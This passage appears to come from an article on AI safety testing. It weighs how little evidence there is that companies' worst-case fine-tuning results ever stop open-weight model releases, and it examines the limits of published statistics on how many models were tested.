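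Announced release dates provide a little evidence about whether test findings affect launches, because a company can't quietly cancel a release that people are waiting for. OpenAI, Moonshot, Mistral and Thinking Machines announced the models in the table before publishing the weights, and all of them went ahead with the releases. But companies tend to announce a model when they already expect it to pass, so these are the releases that a bad result was least likely to stop.

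Many companies may have no worst-case fine-tuning results to act on. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has any, as with DeepSeek's V3.2, because a company that skipped the tests would release its model in the same way as one that ran them and found nothing concerning.

SemiAnalysis's figure of 3.6 percent for Chinese models counts only published results, so it doesn't measure how many models the companies tested in private. It covers safety tests of any kind, so the share with a published worst-case fine-tuning result can't be higher. It also counts each model separately. If a company tests the largest model in a family and releases eight smaller versions without separate results, only one of the nine models would count as tested, even though the test may provide a lot of information about the other eight.

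Paskov and colleagues avoided that last problem by counting families, but most families also fell short of their standards. So few fine-tuning results have been published that the lack of a clear case in which one stopped a launch is weak evidence that such results never do.
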